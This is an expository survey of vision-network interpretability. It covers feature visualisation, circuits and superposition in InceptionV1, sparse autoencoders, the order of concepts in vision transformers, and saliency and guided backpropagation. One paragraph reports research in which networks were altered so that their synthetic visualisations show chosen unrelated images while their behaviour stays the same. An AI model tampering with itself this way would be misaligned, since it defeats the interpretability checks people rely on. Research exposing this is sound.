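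Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation without further constraints produces images full of noise. They don't fully understand why, but they think strides and pooling play an important part, because each adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient on its way back to the pixels.

Later regularisers therefore target the noise more directly. One option is to penalise the total variation, the differences between neighbouring pixels:

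$$\sum_{i,j} (I_{i+1,j} - I_{i,j})^2 + (I_{i,j+1} - I_{i,j})^2.$$

The penalty is now zero for the ten equal pixels and 100 for each neighbouring pair of alternating ones. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect, but both methods also suppress real edges. Shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly before each step means that only patterns that survive these changes keep growing. Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels and rotated it by up to 5 degrees. They also optimised the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, which made high frequencies grow more slowly.

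The most realistic pictures come from using a learned prior, usually a second network that can generate only natural-looking images. It is then unclear which details come from the unit and which from the generator. The same doubt applies to the lighthouse picture that Gale and colleagues reproduced, because it was made with a constraint favouring realistic images.

A single picture can also show only part of what activates a unit. For unit 143 of mixed4a, simple optimisation produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once, with a reward for differing from one another. Some of these had no eyes, but fur was common to them all, which indicated that the unit detects a texture rather than dog heads. The photographs that activated the unit were consistent with this and included a spoon with a similar texture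 and colour.

### The sequence from conv2d0 to mixed5b

*Feature Visualization* sorts the layers into five stages. The article's appendix shows every channel from mixed3a onward, with notes on each layer.

| Layer | Stage | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Edges | Stripes at particular orientations |
| mixed3a | Textures | Small repeated textures |
| mixed4a | Patterns | Bookshelves, text, dog eyes |
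| mixed4b, mixed4c | Parts | Billiard balls, trees, wheels, dogs on leashes |
| mixed4d, mixed4e | Objects | Dog snouts, snake heads, turtle shells, sombreros |
| mixed5a | None given | Candles, brass instruments, traffic lights |
| mixed5b | None given | Mostly collages without a clear subject |

The stages are loose, with dogs on leashes listed under "parts" and dog snouts under "objects", and the notes are the researchers' impressions, not counts. Units also do not become steadily easier to name in later layers, because some start to respond to several unrelated concepts at mixed4d, and by mixed5b units no longer seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas. In the VGG-16 that Bau and colleagues scored, by contrast, the last convolutional layer matched the most kinds of object. That network was trained on scenes, and its units only had to overlap with a labelled object to count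 as a match, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Receptive field size can explain only the first part of the sequence. Along the path with the largest windows, the field is 19 pixels wide at conv2d2, 59 at mixed3a, 91 at mixed3b and 171 at mixed4a. At mixed4b it reaches 235 pixels, wider than the 224-pixel input. Field size therefore can't explain why snake heads appear two layers after billiard balls.

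In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), Olah and colleagues catalogued the early layers in more detail, sorting all 1,056 units of the first five layers into families by hand. Line detectors make up about a quarter of conv2d2, which also contains tiny curve detectors. Small circle and eye detectors appear in mixed3a, and detectors for object boundaries and crude heads appear in mixed3b.

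This inventory disagrees with some labels from Network Dissection, an automatic method. Network Dissection matched one mixed3b unit most closely with "cat", but the unit appeared to detect whiskers pointing left. It also named other units that looked like curve or boundary detectors after objects with which they were weakly correlated. Labelling units by their closest match in a fixed vocabulary can therefore make an early layer seem to detect objects more than it does.

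### Whether the pictures help people predict activations

If a synthetic image shows what a unit responds to, seeing it should help people predict which new photographs will activate the unit. Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a unit and chose which of two photographs activated it more strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

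The synthetic images were clearly informative, but ordinary photographs were more useful and are easier to obtain. The test somewhat favours photographs, because the references then resemble the images that people have to judge. It also rewards knowing what tends to appear alongside a feature. For example, if a wheel detector usually responds in pictures of roads, a participant can do well by looking for roads. The main argument for optimisation in *Feature Visualization* is that it separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it, which this test doesn't measure.

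Zimmermann and colleagues ran a similar experiment on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Photographs again helped more than synthetic images, and none of the larger or more recent networks had units that people found easier to interpret than InceptionV1's.

Synthetic images can also be made deliberately misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues altered networks so that activation maximisation produced unrelated pictures of their choice, while the networks' behaviour on photographs hardly changed. This works because synthetic images differ enough from photographs for a small added circuit to distinguish them and respond differently to each. There is no reason to suspect such tampering in the standard InceptionV1, but the experiment shows that a unit's synthetic image need not reflect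 its response to photographs, so the image needs support from other evidence.

### A curve detector and a car detector in the weights

Google Research's announcement of *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes InceptionV1 as using edges to detect textures, textures to detect patterns, and patterns to detect parts. Pictures of separate layers can't establish this, because they only show what is present at each depth. The network's weights provide evidence of how the layers are connected, so *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces how units in one layer feed units in the next. It calls a group of connected units, together with its weights, a circuit.

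To the weighted sum that unit $c$ computes at position $p$, earlier unit $d$ at offset $q$ contributes

$$w_{c,d}(q)\, a_d(p+q).$$

When the earlier unit is active at that offset, it excites the later unit if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Many of InceptionV1's branches contain a narrow intermediate layer. For these, Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights and ignore the ReLU between them, so the result is an approximation.

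Ten curve detectors in mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Their strongest inputs come from line detectors and smaller curve detectors. The weights from a small curve detector with a similar orientation are positive along an arc, so the larger unit adds up evidence for short pieces of curve that touch the arc at each point. Small curve detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. The arrangement of weights rotates with the larger detector's orientation.

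A car detector in mixed4c has a similar arrangement. A window detector in mixed4b excites it at the top of its field and inhibits it at the bottom, while a wheel detector does the reverse. A car-body detector also excites it, especially towards the bottom. These connections are much better evidence of sensitivity to spatial layout than a picture containing windows and wheels, which a unit that ignored their positions could also produce. Although there is evidence that ImageNet networks depend heavily on local details, at least one late unit combines parts according to where they are. However, the result doesn't show how much the class score for a car depends on this unit.

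Researchers can also use weights to test an explanation of the curve detector. If the explanation is right, weights set by hand to follow it should produce a unit that behaves the same way. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built such a network in *Curve Circuits*, and its units approximated the learned ones across a range of curve radii and orientations.

But the weights can't replace the other methods. Olah (2020) points out in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that researchers can interpret the weights only once they know what the earlier units respond to. That knowledge comes partly from pictures and photographs. An error in naming the wheel detector would carry over into the account of the car detector. Olah and colleagues also found many smaller weights into the curve detectors that they could not explain.

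The evidence is strongest for the curve detectors, because several other tests are consistent with the weights. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues drew artificial curves and varied their orientation, radius and colour. Some drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Colour made little difference, and rounded shapes activated the units more than angles did. But tiny changes in orientation or radius could change the activation dramatically, so the units are not very robust.

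For one of the ten units, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images from across the unit's range of activation, without seeing the activations. The unit was active in just 11% of cases. The images that activated it most strongly were reliably curves, but most images labelled as curves activated it weakly or not at all. Low hit rates like this led Gale and colleagues to reject the term "object detector". Cammarata and colleagues attribute the low rate here at least partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of clear curves. They prefer to weight each image by its activation, and by that measure curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output. The remaining 45% came from other images, some of which contained faint curves that the labelling had missed.

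### More features than units

Some units have more than one meaning. Unit 55 of mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The synthetic images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, so the unit doesn't seem to detect a subtle property they share. Such polysemantic units make circuits difficult to read. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them has to represent 25 possible relations.

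The car circuit suggests how polysemantic units arise. In mixed4c, one unit is devoted to cars. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it lets the network store more features than it has units, as long as those features rarely occur together. A feature here is a property of the image represented by a direction in the layer's activations, and a single unit is one possible direction.

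A toy layer shows how this can work. Suppose that unit A responds to dogs facing left and unit B to dogs facing right, and that a car activates both. The next layer can recover three features from these two units with three weighted sums, each followed by a ReLU:

| Image contains | A | B | Left-facing dog: max(0, A − B) | Right-facing dog: max(0, B − A) | Car: max(0, A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
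| Left-facing dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right-facing dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both dogs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scheme works for each object alone but wrongly detects a car when two dogs face opposite ways. If such pairs are rare in the training images, the occasional error may do less harm than using a third unit would.

Larger layers have much more room for this. A layer with $n$ units has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$, and features along these interfere with each other only slightly. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) traces this argument to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The geometry shows that superposition is possible, but not that a particular polysemantic unit is an example of it.

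Superposition is also consistent with the rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues. *Feature Visualization* similarly found that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single units. If features lie along particular directions, some of them close to single units, a random direction will usually mix several features.

### Recovering features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions. It takes the vector $x$ of a layer's activations at one image position and approximates it as

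$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its strength and $b$ is a constant vector. There are more features than units, but only a few should be active at once. In the version that *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes, the strengths come from one layer of weights and a ReLU, $f(x) = \max(0, W x + c)$. Training minimises the average of

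$$\Big\lVert x - b - \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

which is the standard objective given in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), written for strengths that are never negative. The first term measures the reconstruction error and the second penalises active features. In the toy layer, a feature for "car" with direction (1, 1) would describe a car with one active feature instead of two.

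Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers, using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training image. For mixed3b, Gorton used only the 5×5 branch, which contains the known curve detectors, and allowed eight times as many features as units. The ten known detectors left gaps at some orientations. The autoencoder found features that closely matched these detectors and others that filled several of the gaps. In tests with artificial curves, the new features responded at the missing orientations.

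Looking only at single units would suggest that the layer was partly unable to detect curves at these angles. Cammarata and colleagues had already noticed the gaps and thought that "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, helped to fill them. Gorton's autoencoder split one such unit mainly into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature. In autoencoders with a larger $\lambda$, the double-curve feature was weaker and the single-curve features were stronger.

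Gorton had suspected that the remaining double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and this trend supports that view. But it also shows that the features found depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses. The autoencoder is trained to make its reconstructions accurate and sparse, and a feature could serve both aims without being one the network uses. The curve features are credible because they complete a family already established from the weights and artificial stimuli. Gorton presents the other results as examples, not a systematic survey. In one, a boundary detector with a preference for fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one.

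*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses a related method to search for concept directions in VGG16, InceptionV3, EfficientNet and two ResNets. It replaces the autoencoder's ReLU with a sigmoid, whose output always lies between 0 and 1.

### Which layer detects curves, cars or animals

Where InceptionV1 detects a curve depends on the kind of curve. It has curve units in four consecutive layers. Those in conv2d2 are small and respond most strongly to several parallel curves. Those in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but those in mixed3b do not. In mixed4a, curve units are often better described as detectors of particular objects. One that appeared to detect upward curves actually responded to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle.

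A search for single units that detect cars would find a clean detector in mixed4c but might find none in mixed4d, although the information is still there. Counting units can therefore make a concept seem lost when the network has only stored it differently. Examining the weights is better suited to finding where a feature first forms, while read-out classifiers and sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding which later layers carry it.

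Location within a layer raises a similar problem. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) found all 30 curve-related units of mixed3b in its 5×5 branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 units, and put the probability of this happening by chance below 1 in 10²⁰. But when Gorton trained an autoencoder on the whole layer, even the most concentrated features had only about 80% of their positive weight in that branch, and many features seemed spread across branches. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so this well-studied example is not typical of the layer.

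Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the search to mixed4a through mixed4e. These autoencoders keep the 32 strongest features at each position and set the rest to zero, so they need no sparsity penalty. In mixed4b, features concentrated in the 5×5 branch often responded to animals in particular poses or positions. The corresponding features in mixed4c included both pose features and general animal features, and those in mixed4d and mixed4e were more specific to species. For example, features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b fed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which fed features for white fluffy dogs and dogs' legs in mixed4d.

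This suggests that one kind of feature can persist across neighbouring layers while becoming more specific, so assigning "animals" to a single layer would be arbitrary. The evidence is preliminary because Bozoukov relies on selected examples and two-dimensional maps of the features in mixed4b and mixed4c. The maps have a similar overall shape, but layers with different features could also produce similar shapes.

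In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) try to trace such paths automatically for named concepts. They trained a three-layer network to separate even from odd digits and a five-layer one to separate carnivores from herbivores. For the digits, they defined 21 concepts on three levels: strokes, local shapes and whole digits. They scored every filter on every concept for each image, then measured how similarly the scores for two concepts in neighbouring layers ranked the images. A strong correlation between "cornered shape" in one filter and "digit 7" in a later one counts as a path from the corner to the digit.

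Such a correlation is weaker evidence than a circuit. Every 7 has a corner, so the two scores would tend to rise together even if no weight connected the filters. Mu and colleagues score a filter by overlaying a picture of its learned pattern on the photograph and running the result through the whole network, so the score partly reflects what the other filters do with the altered image. To show that the later filter uses the corner, they would need to find the weights connecting the two filters, or switch off the earlier one and measure the change in the later one.

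## The order of concepts in a residual network and in vision transformers

In most CNNs, early layers have narrow receptive fields, and little computation comes before them. Either fact could explain why these layers respond to colours and edges. Vision transformers help separate the two explanations, because attention can reach the whole image from the first layer. If narrow receptive fields were the main cause, transformers could have object detectors almost from the start.

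A vision transformer turns each image patch, often 16×16 pixels, into a list of numbers called a vector. Each block then updates these vectors, first using several attention heads to mix information between patches, then using a small fully connected network to process each patch separately.

### How widely early attention reaches

If a head gives patch $j$ the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ when it updates patch $i$, its attention distance is

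$$D_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\lVert p_i - p_j \rVert,$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the patches' positions and the weights add up to 1. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the ViT, reports that some heads in the lowest layers already draw on most of the image, while others stay local.

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found the same mixture of local and global heads in the lower layers and only global heads in the highest ones. They also used gradients to measure effective receptive fields, which were larger in the lower layers of transformers than in those of ResNets. Early transformer layers therefore use both nearby and distant parts of the image.

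### Labelling units with an image–text model

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) labels units in four transformers and a ResNet-50 to find out what each layer responds to. A unit in a transformer is one of the numbers in a patch's vector, and it plays the same role as a channel in a CNN. The paper uses the method from *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), which needs only a collection of photographs and a list of words, whereas Network Dissection's IoU scoring needs labelled images.

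CLIP converts images and text into vectors whose inner product is large when the text fits the image. CLIP-Dissect computes this product for every photograph and every word, then uses a softmax to turn each photograph's values into probabilities $p(m \mid i)$ for word $m$ and image $i$. It also reduces a unit's response to each photograph to one number, normally the average over positions, and ranks the photographs by it. The score of word $m$ for unit $k$ is

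$$\sum_i \log\big(1 + w_{ki}\,(p(m \mid i) - 1)\big) - \log p(m).$$

The weight $w_{ki}$ is 0.998 for the unit's top image, falls steadily to 0.97 for the hundredth and is 0 for all others. If CLIP gives "green" a probability of 0.001 for an image, that image lowers the word's score by 5.8 if it ranks first and by 3.5 if it ranks hundredth. The last term, $p(m)$, estimates how well the word fits the top images of the layer's units in general, so words that fit almost every unit score lower. The word with the highest score becomes the label.

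Oikarinen and Weng checked the method on the output units of a ResNet-50, whose correct names are the class names. It chose the right name from the 1,000 class names for 95% of the units. Hidden units are harder because they need not have a single meaning. Two raters judged whether the labels fitted a unit's top ten images, and the average score out of 1 was 0.82 at the first layer, 0.55 in the middle and 0.70 at the last stage.

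### Colours first, objects and organisms last

Dorszewski and colleagues studied four transformers, which each have 12 blocks with 768 units and differ mainly in their training. They used the 113,305 photographs in ImageNet's validation set and Broden, and a word list of the 20,000 most common English words. In each layer, they kept only labels that scored above that layer's mean, which left about 310 to 330 units.

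They sorted the remaining 1,450 words into categories. Colours were the largest category in the first layer of every transformer and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, while objects and natural things such as animals and plants dominated the late ones. The number of different concepts rose from fewer than 100 in early layers to about twice that in late ones. Many early units shared a label; for example, 19 units in the first layer of the supervised transformer were labelled "green".

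| Transformer | Training | Where it differed from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | Class labels | Tended to have the most distinct concepts |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images without labels | Places and activities peaked in the middle layers |
| MAE | Reconstructing hidden parts of images | Almost half of the labelled middle-layer units detected textures or materials |
| CLIP | Images paired with text | About a quarter of the labelled late units detected activities |

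ResNet-50 showed the same general order. In the middle layers, it had more texture units than the transformers but fewer units for objects and natural things. The comparison doesn't show whether architecture caused these differences, because the networks' training also differed. ResNet-50 learned to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while three of the transformers learned without class labels and the supervised one learned from ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet.

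Dorszewski and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the transformers on two specialised tasks, both of which reduced the number of distinct concepts in late layers. After training on eight types of blood cell, the networks had more units for colours and textures and fewer for objects, organisms and activities. After training on 200 bird species, they also had more units for colours, but units for natural things increased only slightly on average. CLIP accounted for much of that increase, while DINOv2 hardly changed and still had the highest accuracy, at 87%. The fine-tuned networks may have learned details that the labels don't describe, because a word that fits everyday photographs is unlikely to describe the nucleus of a blood cell.

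### How much of the order comes from the method

As with Network Dissection's counts of unique detectors, the number of distinct concepts rises partly because English has many more common words for objects than for colours. The 19 "green" units count as one concept, even though they may respond to different shades or arrangements of green.

The threshold also hides differences between layers. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the labels above each layer's own mean, so the layers have a similar number of labelled units even if far more units are interpretable in some layers than in others. They acknowledge this and report that a fixed threshold would give DINOv2 more concepts without changing the results for categories. Either way, the results leave out more than half of the units.

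CLIP has its own biases. Oikarinen and Weng found that it labelled one early ResNet unit "zebra" when the unit probably detected stripes, and another "underwater" when it probably detected blue. Such errors can't explain why colours dominate in early layers, because they would make object detectors seem more common there than they are. In late layers, the same bias could exaggerate the number of object detectors, because CLIP might also give the label "zebra" to a unit that responds to striped fur.

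The probing photographs also matter, because most show whole objects or scenes. CLIP-Dissect ignores where in a photograph a unit responds, so it can easily miss a small local pattern. This problem appears in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), in which people named 6,600 sparse-autoencoder features from all layers of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. Early features seemed uninterpretable until the annotators could see which patch activated them most. One first-layer feature detected L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lined up with the patch grid.

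Those annotators also found a progression from colours and lines to objects, which is good evidence that CLIP's biases did not create the order. The supervised ViT had curve detectors in its second layer, each for a particular angle, similar to those in InceptionV1. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), images made by activation maximisation also progress from edges and textures to concrete objects.

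However, this order is only weak evidence of which features a network uses. In *From Noise to Narrative* (2025), sparse autoencoders trained on a transformer's responses to random noise still found low-level concepts in early layers and coherent high-level ones in late layers. The transformer itself had been trained on real images, so its late layers may contain many directions that look meaningful, including some it never uses.

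### Simple features that stay available

A last layer with few colour units may still carry information about colour. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) worked backwards through the network in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*. They extracted 10,000 features from the penultimate layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and asked how early each one was available.

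For a feature with value $z$, they measured how much information a linear read-out could recover about it from each of the network's $n$ layers. The feature's complexity is

$$K(z) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I(f_\ell \to z),$$

where $f_\ell$ stands for the activations of layer $\ell$ and $I$ for the recoverable information. Suppose a network had four layers and $I = 1$ meant perfect recovery. A feature with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1 would have a complexity of 0.05, and one with scores of 0, 0, 0.2 and 1 would have a complexity of 0.7.

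The simplest features included sky and sea colours, lines and blurred backgrounds, while the most complex included whiskers, insect legs, ears and curves. The curves are surprising because InceptionV1 has curve detectors in its early layers. But Fel and colleagues began with directions in the penultimate layer, where a "curve" feature may depend on much more context than an early detector does. The measure can also overestimate complexity, because an early layer may contain a feature in a form that a linear read-out can't recover.

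Simple features can reach the end of a ResNet through its skip connections, because each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. Fel and colleagues compared the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features with the activations in the skip branch, which carries the input unchanged, and in the main branch, which computes what the block adds. After the third block, the skip branch already carried nearly all the information about the simple features. The complex features built up gradually in both branches.

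Fel and colleagues also estimated each feature's average contribution to the class scores, and the largest contributions came mostly from simple features. This pattern was absent after the first epoch of training and clear by the last.

Transformers seem to carry information forward even more strongly. Raghu and colleagues found that the skip branch was larger relative to the other branch in a ViT than in a ResNet. When they trained ViTs without skip connections in one block, the layers before and after that block had dissimilar representations.

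*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) weights each feature by its contribution to later features and to the prediction, instead of counting labels. By that measure, perceptual features had the largest share at every depth, and the shares of object-level and abstract features rose only gradually.

### Object categories and typical colours

Most transformers add a class token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on this token at each of DINOv2's 40 layers. They asked whether features that responded to several ImageNet classes matched a broader category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree.

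A feature's coverage is the number of classes that activate it, divided by the number of classes in the smallest WordNet category containing them all. One feature at layer 24 responded to seven bird species and had a coverage of 0.119, so it missed most of the birds. At layer 36, 90 features that responded to several classes had full coverage, including ones for whales, woodwind instruments and warships.

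In the early layers, the class token contained almost no information about the class. Olson and colleagues write in their discussion that early layers align better with the hierarchy, which contradicts their own results. The patches may still contain class information when the class token doesn't. Raghu and colleagues found that in the first half of a ViT, the class token passes mainly through the skip connections while the patch vectors change more. The late appearance of categories in DINOv2 may therefore partly reflect when the class token collects them from the patches.

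Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, tested linear read-outs at every layer of five transformers. They converted photographs of 708 kinds of object to greyscale, then trained one classifier to name the object and another to name its typical colour, such as yellow for a banana. They tested the colour classifier on kinds of object that were not in its training data.

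Object recognition improved with depth in all five networks. Accuracy for typical colour peaked at 40% to 44%, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common colour. It usually rose from the early to the middle layers but fell in the last layers of some networks, most clearly in ViT-MAE and less so in SigLIP and DINOv2. Chen and colleagues suggest that the last layers become specialised for the training task.

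This late fall does not confirm that colour detectors disappear. The classifier had no visible colour to read, so it measured what the network associates with an object, not whether the network detects green pixels. The last layers may also still contain the information in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

### Depth, architecture and training data

Narrow receptive fields are probably not the main reason that simple concepts come first. BagNet's final receptive field is as narrow as that of an early AlexNet layer, yet the network can identify many ImageNet classes because it applies many layers to each patch. Early transformer layers have wide receptive fields but perform little computation, and they respond mostly to colours and simple patterns. Dorszewski and colleagues likewise suggest that complex concepts may need the repeated nonlinear steps that come with depth.

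The transformer evidence is an imperfect test of whether depth produces the order, because many early heads attend locally and many early features describe a single patch. Raghu and colleagues found that large transformers trained only on ImageNet did not learn to attend locally in their early layers, and performed worse. If units in those networks also went from colours to objects, that would be stronger evidence that depth is the cause.

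Architecture affects how early concepts appear more than it affects their order. Raghu and colleagues found that a ResNet needed more layers than a ViT to reach similar representations, with the lower half of the ResNet's layers resembling roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's. Skip connections also determine how much early information remains available in later layers.

The training data and task mainly affect which concepts the later layers contain. CLIP probably has many activity units because captions often describe what people are doing. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) found that transformers first recognised objects and text separately, and only in the deepest layers connected the written words in an image with the things they name. The connection was strongest in networks trained to match images with text, although larger networks and images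 containing more text partly made up for not having this training.

*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) argues that the order does not come purely from data, because colours and textures peaked early and objects late in CLIP on all eight datasets tested. But the same trained CLIP processed all eight, so the result shows only that the order is stable across different test images. The four transformers that Dorszewski and colleagues compared are better evidence that the order would hold with different training data, because they showed a similar order after training on different image collections and tasks.

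## Guided backpropagation and the networks it fits

Guided backpropagation differs from ordinary backpropagation only in how it handles ReLUs, so if it fits fewer networks than ordinary backpropagation does, its ReLU rule must be the reason.

### The gradient of a class score

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient to show which pixels influence a class score. They began with a linear classifier,

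$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c,$$

where $I$ is the image written as one long list of pixel values and $w_c$ holds one weight for each value. In such a classifier, the size of a weight shows how strongly its pixel affects the score.

A CNN's score is not a linear function of the image. But near a particular photograph $I_0$, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by one:

$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^T (I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

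A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, and the saliency map keeps the largest in size,

$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|,$$

where $k$ runs over the colours. If the derivatives for red, green and blue at some pixel are 0.01, −0.03 and 0.02, the map shows 0.03. The sign is lost, so the map doesn't reveal whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

If a network consists only of convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling, the approximation is exact for small enough changes, because the score stays linear until a ReLU turns on or off or a different position becomes the maximum in a pooling window. The approximation may be poor for a large change, such as covering a dog's face with a grey square.

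A saliency map also measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. In the linear classifier, a pixel with value 0 contributes nothing to the score but has high saliency if its weight is large.

To test whether the maps locate objects, Simonyan and colleagues entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. They used the most salient 5% of pixels to model the object's colours and the least salient 30% to model the background's. A segmentation algorithm then separated the object from the background, and they drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object. They did this for each of the network's five most probable classes.

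Their error rate was 46.4%. This was worse than the winner's 29.9% but better than the 50.0% of their own entry from the year before, and both of those entries had trained on labelled boxes. The maps therefore contain information about where objects are. It's hard to say how much, because the colour segmentation also helped locate the objects and they didn't compare their method with a trivial one, such as always drawing a box in the middle.

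### A deconvnet compared with the gradient

Simonyan and colleagues compared the deconvnet with the gradient one type of layer at a time.

For a convolution, let $z_c(p)$ be the weighted sum that filter $c$ computes at position $p$, before the ReLU. Raising the input $x_d(u)$ by a small amount changes this sum in proportion to the weight between them, which is $w_{c,d}(u - s\,p)$ for stride $s$. If $f$ is the activation we want to visualise, the chain rule adds up the effects over all filters and positions:

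$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d(u)} = \sum_c \sum_p w_{c,d}(u - s\,p)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_c(p)}.$$

This is the deconvnet's filtering step, with a derivative in place of the rectified map.

At a max-pooling layer, the gradient goes only to the position that held the maximum, which is also where the deconvnet's switch sends its signal.

Backpropagation and the deconvnet differ only at the ReLUs, where backpropagation passes the signal back if the forward input was positive, and the deconvnet passes it back if the backward signal itself is positive.

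The deconvnet also starts from the value of the chosen activation, while backpropagation starts from 1. This difference only rescales the picture. AlexNet also has normalisation layers, and a deconvnet passes its signal through them unchanged. Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, found that this had little effect on the pictures.

Simonyan and colleagues concluded that gradient-based visualisation generalises the deconvnet, because one can compute a gradient for a unit in any layer, including a fully connected one. Their maps were for class scores, which come from the last fully connected layer. Zeiler and Fergus had projected back only from convolutional layers, but a deconvnet can also start from a fully connected layer. Such a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $A$ and adds a constant, so a deconvnet can reverse it by multiplying by the transpose $A^T$. Mahendran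 and Vedaldi ran deconvnets this way from AlexNet's last fully connected layer.

### A network without switches

A more serious limitation of the deconvnet appeared when Springenberg and colleagues built networks without max-pooling. In *Striving for Simplicity*, they tested which parts of a CNN are necessary by replacing each max-pooling layer with a stride-2 convolution. Pooling was unnecessary, at least on CIFAR-10, where their best network of this kind had an error of 9.08%, compared with 9.74% for the version with pooling. Adding the extra convolutions but keeping the pooling gave 9.31%, so much of the improvement came from the additional layers.

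They then trained a network with 12 convolutional layers on ImageNet. Its top prediction was wrong for 41.2% of images, compared with 40.7% for AlexNet, which has about six times as many weights.

A network without max-pooling has no switches to record. In principle this is an advantage, because a deconvnet can then project a unit back to pixels without a photograph, and the picture depends only on the weights. For the first three layers, this produced one clear pattern per filter. The usual Gabor filters, stripes that fade out towards the edges, appeared only in the third layer.

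Both networks detect stripes at about the same scale, although AlexNet does so in its first layer and the new network in its third. The new network's second layer has 1×1 kernels, which don't widen the receptive field. By the receptive-field recursion, its third layer's field is only 19 pixels wide, compared with 11 for AlexNet's conv1.

In the higher layers, the deconvnet no longer produced sharp, recognisable structure. Springenberg and colleagues attributed this to those layers' greater invariance. If a unit responds to dogs' faces in many poses, no single pattern of pixels represents what it detects, so a clear picture requires information from a particular photograph. In AlexNet, the switches supplied that information. Backpropagation also gets such information from the ReLUs, because the forward pass determines which of them are on.

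### Three rules for a ReLU

Guided backpropagation adds this information to the deconvnet. If $z$ is the forward input to a ReLU and $g$ the signal arriving from the layer above, the three methods pass on

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient:}\quad & g' = g \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0],\\
\text{deconvnet:}\quad & g' = g \cdot \mathbf{1}[g > 0],\\
\text{guided backpropagation:}\quad & g' = g \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\cdot \mathbf{1}[g > 0],
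\end{aligned}
$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.guided_backprop* gives the same guided rule and describes it as the method's only change to backpropagation.

Suppose a layer has four units with these values:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input $z$ | 1 | −2 | 3 | −1 |
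| Backward signal $g$ | 2 | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| Gradient | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

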